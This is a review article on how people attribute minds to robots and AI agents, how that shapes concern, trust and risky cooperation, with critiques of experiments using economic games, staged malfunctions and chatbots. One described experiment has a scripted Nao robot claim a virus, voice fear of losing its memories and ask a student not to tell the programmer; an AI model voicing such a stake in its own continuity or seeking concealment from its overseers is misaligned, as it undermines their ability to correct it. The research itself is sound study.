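# Anthropomorphism and concern for robots and AI agents: when it helps cooperation and when it leads people to take risks

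## Seeing a mind in a machine, caring about it, and cooperating under risk

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, especially a mind, to something that is not human. People do this with pets and cars, and readily with robots and software agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps with some independence. People who see a mind in a machine may also come to care what happens to it. This concern can help them cooperate better with the machine, and it can also lead them to give up money, time or safety for it.

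A team that finds a suspicious package beside a road can send either a robot or a person to inspect it. If the package explodes, a person may die, while losing the robot means a repair bill, so the team should send the robot. Now suppose that the robot has a name, that the team has worked with it for a year, and that it gives a falling whine when its battery runs low. One member hesitates to send it and walks over to look first. This example is invented, but *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) cites a report of military squads that bonded with their bomb-disposal robots and then hesitated to send them into dangerous territory.

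Several steps lead from the robot's whine to the team member's walk. The team member takes the name and the whine as cues and attributes a mind to the robot, perhaps believing it is frightened. This may bring social concern, which means giving weight to an agent's welfare or goals for its own sake. Concern may then change the team member's choice about who takes the risk, and whether that choice turns out well depends on what is in the package. Any of these steps can fail. A person may hear the whine without attributing a mind to the robot, attribute a mind without caring, or care a good deal and still send the robot. An experiment that records only a robot's looks and people's willingness to help it therefore doesn't show whether they attributed a mind to it or cared about it.

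The package is a case of risky cooperation, meaning joint action in which a person can lose something if the partner fails or if the person protects the partner. A team may care too little about its robot, use it carelessly and lose it when it is needed, or care so much that it loses a person protecting the robot.

### Anthropomorphism, design, trust and politeness

Most later work cites the definition in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which is that people anthropomorphize when they read human-like characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions into the real or imagined behaviour of a nonhuman agent. This makes anthropomorphism an act of the observer, distinct from human-like design, in which the maker adds a face, voice, name or life story that invites the observer to see a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language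 Models*, make the same distinction and call the maker's part "anthropomimesis". Experimenters often compare a personified robot, presented with a name, character or feelings, with the same robot presented as equipment. Because the hardware is the same, any difference in how people behave must come from the presentation.

A driving experiment shows why the terms need to be kept separate. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. To test whether this human-like design led people to anthropomorphize the car, the researchers asked how smart it was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. Ratings for Iris were about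 two thirds of a standard deviation higher than for the unnamed self-driving car. People also trusted Iris more, by about half a standard deviation on the combined measure of trust, but did not like it significantly more. The four questions are mostly about competence, and a driver could rate any well-made navigation software highly on them. The result is therefore better evidence that people trust a car that seems to think than that they regard it as a being with feelings.

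*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Overtrust is relying on an agent more than its reliability justifies, and people can do this without feeling any affection for the agent. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The team member who walks up to the package has the opposite problem, because they may think the robot perfectly capable of the job and still not want to send it.

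Trust and concern often rise together. In *Who Sees Human?*, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) found that people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize gave agents more moral care and concern, and also placed more responsibility and trust in them. A study that reports only "positive attitudes" towards a robot doesn't show whether people trust it, care about it, or both. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Accurate information about a machine's error rate should correct overtrust, but there is no obvious reason why it should make anyone less sorry to see the machine destroyed.

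Politeness is weaker evidence than either, because someone who thanks a chatbot may have attributed a mind to it or may just be polite out of habit. Reeves and Nass (1996) asked people to evaluate a computer's performance, and people gave kinder answers when that computer asked the questions than when a different computer did. People treat one another the same way, but this doesn't show that they believed the computer had feelings. According to one long-standing account, which Banks and Li (2026) compare with its rivals in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, people follow familiar social scripts with machines without attributing minds to them, and even while denying that they have minds. For a similar reason, Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, ask researchers to measure "mindless" and "mindful" anthropomorphism separately.

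### Two kinds of mind: experience and agency

People can attribute some mental capacities to a character without attributing others. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, adults, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters, and found two groups.

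Perceived experience is how much people think an agent can feel, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. A team member who thinks the robot would suffer if a blast tore off its arm is attributing experience to it. Perceived agency is how much people think an agent can plan, act and be responsible for its actions, which includes self-control, memory and telling right from wrong. A team member who thinks the robot worked out a safer route to the package, and deserves the blame if the route was bad, is attributing agency to it. People can attribute much more of one than the other; respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience.

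Experience and agency were linked to different moral judgements. When respondents said which character they would find more painful to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and only weakly with agency (0.26). When they said which character more deserved punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). If that holds for machines, people are likely to protect robots that seem to feel and to hold robots responsible when they seem to plan.

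That "if" matters because the correlations rest on average scores for 13 characters. Only one was a robot, so the correlations mostly describe how people rank babies, dogs and gods. The two groups also overlap, since consciousness and pride each belonged almost equally to both in the detailed results of Gray and colleagues. Banks and Li mention two later accounts that divide mind perception into three parts. Still, a division between feeling and doing has held up well enough for experimenters to manipulate each separately, as in the games described below.

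Machines tend to score in the middle on agency and low on experience, the capacity to feel, and recent AI has changed this less than one might expect. Banks and Li recruited people at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum, and asked them to rate AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Participants then talked for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie, and rated its experience at 2.29 on average. Individual ratings of Jackie's experience ranged widely, from 1 to 5.64, and a risk to people's safety could come from the few people who gave the highest ratings.

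### A number for concern

Economists have a standard way to write down how much one party's fortunes matter to another:

U = own payoff + w × agent's payoff

U is how good an option seems to the person choosing. The concern weight, w, is how much one unit of gain or loss to the agent matters to that person, relative to one unit of their own.

A person with w = 0 doesn't care about the agent's fate in itself. They may still look after a robot because it is expensive, but that expense belongs under "own payoff". A person with a positive w will accept some loss to spare the agent a larger one: at w = 0.25, they will give up one dollar if it saves the agent more than four. A person with a negative w counts the agent's loss as a gain. At w = −0.5, they would pay up to 50 cents to take a dollar from the agent, as someone might with a machine they resent or one that plays for a rival.

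In the package example, suppose going in person carries an expected harm of 10 units. Sending the robot carries an expected loss of 4 units to the person, from repairs and delay, and 20 units to the robot, as the person imagines it. If w is the weight the person gives to the robot's loss, going in person is worth −10 and sending the robot is worth −4 − 20w. The two are equal at w = 0.3, so the person sends the robot if w is lower and goes if it is higher. This threshold rises if the robot is cheaper to repair or the package is more dangerous, which means the person has to care more about the robot before going in its place.

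The "20 units" is hard to interpret when the partner is a robot, because the loss depends on what the person believes about the robot, whereas a human partner has a real loss to estimate. Someone who thinks the robot feels nothing may put the figure at zero, and then w makes no difference. Perceived experience could therefore make the robot's loss seem larger or make people care more about a loss of a given size, and a single choice cannot show which. The formula is a standard model of social preferences. In research on robots, it helps sort evidence, chiefly by separating what people do for a machine's sake from what they do because they expect something back from it. It leaves out promises, fairness and the wish to look kind in front of others. When the choice also affects other people, each of them needs a weight too.

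### Four games

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from short games played for money.

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. The giver knows exactly what each choice will cost, so the game involves no risk, and researchers use the amount given to measure altruism.

The trust game starts the same way, but the amount sent triples before it reaches the receiver, who then decides how much to return. Sending money is therefore a risk that depends on the receiver's conduct, since the sender can come out well ahead or lose everything they sent.

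In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Cooperating is risky because the partner always earns more by defecting. In games like this, people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with a human, a finding known as the machine penalty.

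The stag hunt removes the temptation to let a partner down but keeps the risk of being let down. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Neither has a reason to abandon a partner who is sure to go for the stag, so each needs only to be confident that the other will.

A person who cooperates with a robot in any of these risky games may be relying on it, may care about it, or both, because concern can make cooperation worthwhile even when confidence is low. In the trust game, a sender with w above one third gains by sending money even if nothing comes back, because each dollar sent becomes three for the partner. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, anyone with w above two thirds will cooperate whatever they expect the partner to do. In the stag hunt, a selfish player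 should hunt the stag only if the partner is more than 50% likely to join in, but at w = 1 a 25% chance is enough.

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, tried to separate altruism from trust by having the same people play the dictator game and the trust game with bots. In one experiment, 150 participants read that a robot could or could not feel pain, and that it could or could not plan actions and exercise self-control. People gave more in the dictator game to robots described as able to feel, whether or not the robots could plan, and sent more in the trust game to robots described as able to plan, whether or not the robots could feel. If trust-game transfers were mostly gifts, the description of pain should have raised them too. But with 150 people divided among four descriptions, the experiment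 could have missed a modest effect.

Their dictator game also shows a weakness in the formula, which predicts that anyone with w below 1 will keep the whole sum and anyone with w above 1 will give it all away. In a larger experiment by Oudah and colleagues, which varied the bots' pictures, participants gave the more human-looking bots a little over 20% on average. A value of w inferred from behaviour like this gives only the direction of concern and a rough idea of its strength.

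### Stated, simulated and real risk

Studies differ most in what a participant stood to lose.

People risk nothing by saying they would save a robot, and their answer may reflect what they think they ought to value. Gray and colleagues, for example, asked respondents to imagine an event that would destroy all traces of two characters and to say which one they would save.

Experiments that simulate risk show how people act, but the danger is staged. On the second drive in the experiment by Waytz and colleagues, another vehicle pulled out and struck the participant's car, and the researchers recorded heart rate and filmed how startled people looked. The participants reacted to the collision knowing they were in a simulator.

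A risk is real if a person can lose money, time or physical safety. The trust game involves real risk, though the worst outcome is a smaller payment.

Fraune's experiment was partly staged. Students played a price-guessing game in teams of two humans and two robots, and after each round a member of the winning team assigned blasts of noise to all eight players, themselves included. Participants believed that the robots found noise about as unpleasant as humans did and that the blasts could reach 135 decibels, above the threshold of pain, but Fraune capped the volume at 100 decibels. Participants treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team. Each volume could go to only one player, so sparing a robot always meant a louder blast for somebody else. The choices therefore show how participants ranked the players, but not how much noise anyone would have accepted to spare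 a robot.

Findings at one grade of risk may not hold at another. Lee and See draw on an older framework in psychology to explain why. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but time, effort and circumstance come between an intention and an act. In the driving experiment, people did not report significantly more trust in Iris than in the unnamed self-driving car, yet their heart rates and startle responses in the crash indicated more. Questionnaires about robots could err in either direction, since it is easy to promise a sacrifice you won't have to make and embarrassing to admit to worrying about a machine. Researchers cannot ethically put volunteers next to a live bomb, so evidence about that level of danger has to come from people who already do such work, and no experimenter has randomly assigned names to their robots.

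## What makes people attribute a mind to a robot or agent

When a robot makes a falling whine, one teammate may think it is frightened while another does not. In *On seeing human*, the source of the usual definition of anthropomorphism, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo try to explain such differences with three factors: what people know about humans, their wish to predict and control what is around them, and their wish for company.

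### The three-factor theory

People learn early and in detail what it is like to be human. They know far less about what goes on inside a dog or a robot, so they use their knowledge of humans to make sense of it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) lists features that make people more likely to do this with a robot, including a humanlike body, a voice, gestures and signs that the robot belongs to their own group. The theory also predicts that people who know less about machines will anthropomorphize them more. *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (Gena, Manini and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which young children attributed mental states to robots more readily than adults did. Phillips and de Visser expect attributions to become more modest as people get used to robots and learn how they work, though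 at different rates for different people.

In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley describes a study in which people thinking about objects showed activity in the brain regions they use to infer other people's mental states. He takes this as a sign that seeing a mind in a thing may be more than a metaphor. The evidence is indirect, because one brain region can serve several purposes.

The wish to predict and control is known as effectance motivation, a term that *Making meaning by seeing human* traces to the psychologist Robert White in 1959. Treating a thing as having intentions gives people a way to guess what it will do next. The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism among people who like to feel in control, and more towards things that behave unpredictably. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, Deska and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people watched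 a short video of two dogs and credited the less predictable dog with more human-like qualities. This prediction is awkward for engineers because a machine that malfunctions may seem to have more of a mind than one that works.

The wish for company should make lonely people anthropomorphize more, but the evidence conflicts. Phillips and de Visser cite a study in which people who felt cut off from others described their pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic. In another, people whom experimenters had made to feel lonely reported more belief in God and angels. Reminding people of their social connections had the opposite effect. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites similar findings for gadgets and robotic heads. But *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) reports on three studies in China in which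 people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see human traits in robots. Loneliness therefore seems to be an unreliable predictor of who will see a mind in a robot, even if it affects how people think about pets and gods.

### Social habits without belief in a mind

The three-factor theory is about what people come to believe. The rival account, "computers are social actors", holds that people follow social scripts with machines without attributing minds to them. Clifford Nass and colleagues developed it in the early 1990s and held that the response is automatic. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains never had occasion to evolve a separate response to a machine that gives praise, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour. They contrasted this automatic response with anthropomorphism, which they thought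 took conscious effort and therefore tended to lapse when people were tired or distracted.

Nass and colleagues' account predicts that everyone will respond socially to computers, however much experience they have, and that a few decades of familiarity will not change this. The three-factor theory instead predicts that responses will vary with a person's knowledge, uncertainty and need for company.

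*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1994 politeness experiment as closely as the published scripts allowed. A desktop computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, and then displayed the results with praise for its own teaching. Participants rated the session either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room. In 1994, with ten people in each group, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. In Heyselaar's study, with 132 participants, they averaged 5.7 on both.

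Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors, and that they may treat technology this way only while it is new. Neither conclusion is secure. Both of the new averages match the polite score from 1994 rather than the franker one, and Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants were polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data. Comparing raw scores from American students in 1994 with those from Dutch participants three decades later cannot show whether this happened. The conclusion about new technology depends on sorting earlier studies by how novel their machines were, and the sorting seems to suit the conclusion. A text chatbot from 2003, which produced no effect, counts as familiar technology, while a voice-activated navigation system from 2005, which did produce one, counts as new.

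Other failures involve robots rather than old-fashioned desktops. *One size fits all?* took a task that measures considerate behaviour between people and adapted its setting and materials for robots. Participants still treated robots less considerately than they treated humans. In *"Superhuman" Robots in Teams* (2025), 260 participants dealt with an advanced social robot, and only some of them were interdependent with it. If people apply the rules of human teamwork to machines, interdependence should make them conform more to the robot. It had no effect on conformity, on how far the participants and the robot seemed to form a single group, or on how interactive the encounter seemed. Participants did conform more when the robot displayed extraordinary cognitive abilities, which looks more like deference to competence than a social habit.

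Some researchers expect the account to apply better to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons: language models are still new, and they produce richer social cues than a desktop computer could. This is plausible, but it would be hard to test, because fluent conversation also gives users more reason to believe that a chatbot has a mind. Politeness towards a chatbot would therefore be poor evidence that users are acting out of habit, without that belief.

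### Body, autonomy and purpose

Makers choose a robot's body and what to tell people about it, though they cannot do much about how lonely or anxious their customers are. Phillips and de Visser summarize the usual finding that people attribute more human qualities to robots that look more human. Faces lead people to attribute feelings, social understanding and a sense of right and wrong to a robot, while arms, legs and hands lead them to attribute the ability to act on the physical world.

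Crowell and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment. They showed 99 undergraduates a video of about three and a half minutes in which a student talked with a robot about what it could do and about college football. Some participants saw Nao, a humanoid robot just under two feet tall. Others saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with cameras, speakers and grippers, which used the same script and voice. Before the video, an experimenter told some participants that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted on its own, and the others that a person in another room controlled it. The researchers expected both the humanoid body and the apparent autonomy to increase anthropomorphism.

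Instead, participants ranked human traits such as "thoughtful", "sympathetic" and "jealous" as more applicable to PeopleBot than to Nao. Crowell and colleagues suggest that Nao's size made it look like a toy. The result may also be due to how they measured anthropomorphism. Participants ranked 14 adjectives, seven for human traits and seven for behaviour, including "agile", "active" and "energetic". Anyone who moved "agile" to the top for Nao pushed the human traits down, whatever they thought of Nao's mind. On a separate questionnaire, participants rated Nao as more expressive than PeopleBot. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a human shape reduces anthropomorphism.

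Participants applied more social adjectives, both kind ("friendly") and unkind ("rude"), to a robot they believed was remotely controlled than to one they believed was autonomous. Crowell and colleagues think participants were describing the person controlling the robot. Gena and colleagues mention a similar finding with children, who felt more empathy for a robot that conveyed a remote user's emotions than for one that seemed to express its own. People may treat a machine kindly because they imagine a human acting through it, and an experimenter who doesn't ask about this could mistake their kindness for belief in the machine's mind.

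A robot's purpose can change which kind of mind people attribute to it. For *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) gave people in London libraries and cafés written descriptions of robots. In the first experiment, 151 people read about robots with an economic job, such as helping customers in a shop, robots with a social job, such as keeping lonely people company, or, in a control group, only what the robots could do. In the second, 50 people each rated all three kinds, this time with an explicit statement that the robot was valuable for corporate profits or for social support. Ratings ran from 0 to 100.

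| Robot's purpose | Emotion, first experiment | Cognition, first experiment | Emotion, second experiment | Cognition, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.9 | 68.3 | 27.3 | 57.2 |
| Economic | 13.5 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 58.0 |
| Not stated | 11.6 | 64.6 | 18.8 | 56.0 |

A social purpose raised ratings of emotion by 8 to 14 points but did not change ratings of cognition. The shop robot also talks to people all day, so conversation alone can't explain the difference; companionship seems to matter. Participants may also have reasonably guessed that a company has more reason to give something like emotions to a companion than to a sales assistant. Even so, the social robots scored only about a quarter of the way up the scale. In a later experiment with 172 people, Wang and Krumhuber found that describing a robot as having little economic value lowered ratings of its cognition.

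### A robot that breaks down and talks about fear

The three-factor theory predicts that people will see more of a mind in a machine that misbehaves. Gena and colleagues staged a robot malfunction, and the result seems to support this prediction, although it may have another explanation. Each of 32 master's students in computing did a crossword with a Nao robot that offered hints and compliments. The session went smoothly for half of them. For the others, after five minutes, the robot waved its arms and legs, crawled about and made a gorilla's cry. It then said that it had a virus and was afraid of losing its memories, and asked the student not to tell the programmer.

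Afterwards the students answered questions about the robot's mental states. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated its emotions at an average of 5.75 if they had seen the breakdown and 2.87 if they were in the control group. Twelve of the 16 who saw the breakdown said Nao had seemed capable of feeling emotions, compared with six of the 16 in the control group. Eleven students gave usable answers about their own feelings during the breakdown, and most mentioned fear or sadness.

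These were computing students, who knew better than most people that someone had programmed the robot's speech. If such knowledge makes people less likely to attribute feelings to machines, the effect on these students was small. But the groups were also small, and by a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as twelve against six about 7% of the time. The standard deviations that Gena and colleagues report for the emotion scores, both above 12, are impossible on a ten-point scale. If they are really variances, the difference in scores is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large.

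The staged breakdown also combined a fault with a display of fear, and the answers suggest that the fear caused the difference in scores. If people attribute a mind to a faulty machine in order to predict it, they should credit it with thoughts and intentions as well as feelings, but only the emotion scores differed significantly. The control group had some real faults too, because a weak internet connection slowed the robot's replies. Six of those 16 students thought that something had gone wrong and complained that the robot had not understood or listened to them.

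Chatbots can talk about fear too, but recent measurements suggest that talk alone does not persuade most people that they feel it. Banks and Li's participants rated the AI companion Jackie no higher on experience than AI in general. Both averages were about a fifth of the way up the scale, close to what Wang and Krumhuber found in 2018 for hypothetical robots, although the questions and the people were different. These averages do not show how many people attribute feelings to a machine, and any such number depends on the question. More than a third of the students in Gena's control group answered yes when asked whether Nao had *seemed* capable of feeling emotions, but some of them may have meant only that it displayed emotions convincingly.

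### How harming or helping a robot changes the mind people see in it

How a robot is treated can also lead people to attribute a mind to it. Ward and colleagues found that people reading stories about a robot attributed more capacity for pain to it when someone in the story harmed it than when people treated it properly. They call their explanation "dyad completion". People understand a moral act as having two parties, one who acts and one who feels the result, so when readers see what looks like cruelty without a victim, they fill that role by attributing feelings to the robot.

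If that is right, treating a robot kindly should lead people to see it as able to feel pleasure, just as harming it leads them to see it as able to feel pain. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested this in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, with 129 people in Japan, mostly of student age. Each read a story in which a relative's human-like housework robot, HK-12, breaks down. In one version the reader repairs the robot, and in another the reader only moves it to the next room. In the other two versions, the relative repairs or moves it while the reader watches. Participants then rated the robot's mental capacities and answered questions about how people should treat it.

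Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated its capacity for pleasure higher than those who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). Watching the relative repair it made no difference (p = 0.87). Imagined repair also made people more reluctant to throw the robot away and more willing to say that it deserved protection and compassion, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. People who scored higher on a measure of callousness rated the robot's capacity for pleasure lower, and this effect was about twice as large as the overall effect of helping.

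The versions with the relative contained the same difference between a repaired robot and one in the next room that was still broken, but they produced no effect. This is fairly good evidence that participants weren't simply assuming that a working robot can do more, including feel. It is harder to rule out that people come to value what they have worked on, as they might value a toaster they had mended. Tanibe and colleagues found that ratings of pleasure statistically accounted for the link between helping and kinder attitudes, but they measured both at the same sitting, after the story, so the attitudes could have shaped the ratings. The effect was also weaker for all 11 capacities for experience together than for pleasure alone (p = 0.087 for those who imagined acting). The evidence on helping comes from a single modest experiment about imagined actions.

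The finding matters because it would let concern feed itself. A person helps a robot, sees more feeling in it as a result, cares more about it and so helps again. How far this goes depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose that each act of help leads, through added concern, to r further acts. One initial act then produces

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

acts in all, as long as r is below 1. At r = 0.2 the total is 1.25 and the loop hardly matters. At r = 0.8 the total is 5. If r reaches 1, help keeps growing until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of time or money, puts a stop to it. The experiment with HK-12 gives no value for r, since it covered one imagined repair and no later decision to help.

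Harm could limit itself if a person who damages a robot sees more pain in it and stops. Repeated contact may also weaken the attribution of mind. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked with a chatbot "friend" over three weeks, and their ratings of its believability, its likability and their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. But those people only chatted. A team that spends a year changing its robot's batteries and mending its arm repeatedly does what Tanibe's participants imagined doing once, and it may see more feeling in the robot at the end of the year than at the start.

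## How an attributed mind turns into concern

A team member may be convinced that the robot's whine means fear and still not care. To test whether seeing feelings in a machine makes people care about it, researchers have to vary how much feeling people see, hold everything else constant, and measure what people give up for it. The games that Oudah and colleagues ran with bots come closest to this, and they also test whether caring about a bot and relying on it have different causes.

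### Giving to bots that seem to feel, trusting bots that seem to plan

Oudah and colleagues expected perceived experience to increase altruism, because altruism depends on empathy, and people empathize with those they think have feelings. They expected perceived agency to increase trust, because a partner must be able to plan and act in order to reciprocate.

Their larger experiment used six pictures of a robot's face, ranging from plainly mechanical to fully human. One picture near the middle fell into the "uncanny valley", the drop in liking that people often report for robots that look almost human. The 730 participants in the United States knew that all six bots were machines, and played a dictator game and a trust game with each. Afterwards they rated each picture for experience and agency.

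In the dictator game, people gave more money to bots whose pictures they rated higher on experience, and these ratings accounted for 91% of the variation in giving between pictures. In the trust game, agency ratings accounted for 65% of the variation. Gifts to the bots on the human side of the uncanny valley were about as large as people's gifts to other humans in such games. In the trust game, people sent every bot except the uncanny one more than half their money, which is more than they usually send to humans. Oudah and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion, the tendency to hate being let down by a person more than by a machine.

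The 91% comes from a regression with only six data points, one average per picture. It therefore describes differences between pictures and provides little evidence about how much one person's generosity depends on the feelings that person sees in a face. Each regression also had a single predictor, and perceived agency and perceived experience both generally rose as the faces became more human. The results therefore cannot show that agency is irrelevant to giving or that experience is irrelevant to trust.

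The experience and agency ratings moved in opposite directions only for the uncanny picture, which people rated clearly higher on experience and slightly lower on agency than the picture before it. They sent it less money in the trust game, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also gave it slightly less in the dictator game, where the hypothesis predicts they would give more. Perhaps the face put people off. There is better evidence for two separate motives in the weak correlation (0.26 at most) between how much a person gave a bot in the dictator game and how much the same person sent it in the trust game.

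Oudah and colleagues' experiment with 150 people deals with most of these problems by replacing the changing faces with written statements about pain and planning. It used two pictures, one from near each end of the range, and the choice of picture no longer made a detectable difference to giving (p = 0.76) or trust (p = 0.37). The statement about pain affected giving, and the statement about planning affected trust. This is the most direct evidence that attributing feelings to a machine causes concern for it.

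The experiment had no control group, since every participant read either that the robot could feel pain or that it could not. The difference in giving could therefore come from the first statement making people more generous, the second making them less generous, or both. If the denial accounts for most of the difference, the experiment is better evidence on how to reduce concern than on how to create it. People who learn only one or two facts about a partner may also guess that the researchers want them to act on those facts. The stakes were low too, with participants earning $3.41 on average for the whole session.

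If the split holds up, it is useful to anyone who designs robots for dangerous work. Telling a bomb-disposal team what its robot can plan and do should help the team rely on it without making them more reluctant to lose it. Giving the robot a trembling voice should make the team care about it without giving them any reason to rely on it. Oudah and colleagues advise designers to emphasize a machine's capacity to feel, for example with facial expressions, when people need to act altruistically towards it. By the same reasoning, a robot that people should be ready to sacrifice should not have a face.

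### Friendly descriptions that change little

Designers usually give a robot a name, a body and a manner and hope that people will infer feelings from them; they seldom say outright that it feels pain. This often works when people see the robot on a screen, but it may not work when they meet it in person. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) showed just under 80 people a picture of the humanoid robot Nao with one of two descriptions. Both gave the same facts, but one made the robot sound as if it had more of a mind. Readers of that version rated its mind at 2.79 on a five-point scale, against 2.14 for the other group. In a second online experiment, with about 60 people, participants also gave higher mind ratings to a robot that glanced at its partner, waved, nodded and said "we" than to one that did none of this.

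The researchers then combined the descriptions and the behaviours in an experiment where people solved a puzzle with the real robot, and neither effect appeared. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a short text or video shows people little of the robot, while someone sitting opposite it has much more information. If they are right, online experiments may exaggerate how much a name or a short biography can change the mind people see in a robot they work with.

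In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) looked for concern in an ordinary, nonviolent task. In an online study, 180 people solved a puzzle by following video instructions from either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or Panda, an industrial arm. Half read that the robot was called Charlie, liked helping people and had recently enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. The others read about its cameras and joints. After the puzzle, participants could write in the robot's guestbook, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or move on.

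Most people did something for the robot, but Charlie's life story and humanoid body made little difference. Of the 90 people who read the life story, 57 wrote or signed, compared with 54 of the 90 who read the technical description. The figures were 59 with the humanoid body and 52 without it. On an empathy questionnaire scored from 0 to 4, the average was 2.06 with the life story and 1.86 without it, and 2.05 with the humanoid body and 1.87 without it. Neither difference in empathy was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.09), though both were in the expected direction, and Schömbs and colleagues had planned the sample to detect medium effects, not small ones.

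A check found that the life story did not make people rate the robot as significantly more human-like, so there was little reason to expect it to increase their concern. This explains only part of the result, because the humanoid body did raise the ratings. People apparently saw Pepper as more human-like than an industrial arm without feeling much more for it. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Schömbs and colleagues found signs that a person's own tendency to anthropomorphize may matter more for empathy than the robot's design.

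Describing a robot in human-like terms can even reduce the help people give it. Schömbs and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people donated more money to repair a robot when its description was technical than when it was human-like. In a second experiment, the researchers explained what the repair would achieve, and the human-like description drew slightly more. The human-like description in the first experiment may have obscured the robot's need for repair. Those donors seem to have been paying for a working machine, so their motive was "own payoff" or the good of other users rather than concern for the robot.

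### Kindness that costs almost nothing

People do respond to stronger displays of emotion, at least when responding is easy. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled 20 pictures with a chatbot. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong, then apologized and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours. The researchers varied whether it was named "Jamie" and had a human silhouette or was named "AI-Bot-002" and had a robot picture, whether it described its troubles emotionally or flatly, and whether it used emojis.

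All three features made people's messages more comforting. Two raters scored the messages from 1 to 9, where scores up to 3 meant no support and 4 to 6 meant limited sympathy. Li and colleagues report averages on a logarithmic scale, which convert to typical scores of about 1.7 for the chatbot with none of the features and 4.4 for the chatbot with all three. So even the most human-like version typically drew only limited sympathy, such as a message telling it not to worry because everyone makes mistakes.

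Emotional wording most clearly affected what people said they felt, raising ratings of sympathy, tenderness and similar feelings from 3.26 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale. It also raised their agreement that they would help the chatbot out of trouble, for instance by correcting a wrong label, but only from 3.76 to 4.11 out of 5. The human name and the emojis had no significant overall effect on this willingness to help. People seem more willing to offer comforting words than to offer work, even hypothetically.

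Li and colleagues conclude that empathy explains why the name and the emotional wording made people kinder. Their statistical model fits this, but participants rated their empathy after the conversation in which they could comfort the chatbot. Someone who has just written three kind messages may conclude that they felt sorry for it. The explanation also fits the emoji result less well, because emojis led participants to comfort the chatbot more without significantly raising their empathy. That looks more like the social habit that Nass and colleagues described than like concern.

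A failing robot that talks about its fear can also keep people helping for longer. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić, 2024), 220 people read captions from a small robot trying to shop for groceries while its eyesight failed. At each of 24 steps, the robot asked for help and the participant clicked yes or no. Participants read a sad, funny or neutral version. In the sad one, the robot said it feared that someone would have to take it apart to repair it.

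The odds of saying yes at every step were 3.3 times as high with the sad story as with the neutral one, while the funny story made no significant difference. The sad story delayed the first refusal, but many people who refused once later started helping again, and the total number of yes answers did not differ significantly between the stories. The stories also did not affect how much empathy people reported at the end.

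The pilot study is more informative than the main experiment in one respect, because agreeing to help took participants a little more time. A refusal ended the pilot session, whereas participants in the main experiment went through all 24 steps whatever they answered. By the fifth step of the pilot, 69 of 103 people were still helping the sad robot, compared with 56 of 103 for the funny one and 40 of 102 for the neutral one. Frederiksen and colleagues also asked at each step whether people felt sorry for the robot, and 95% of those who did went on to help. The question itself may have encouraged this, since it would be odd to say that you pity a robot and then click no.

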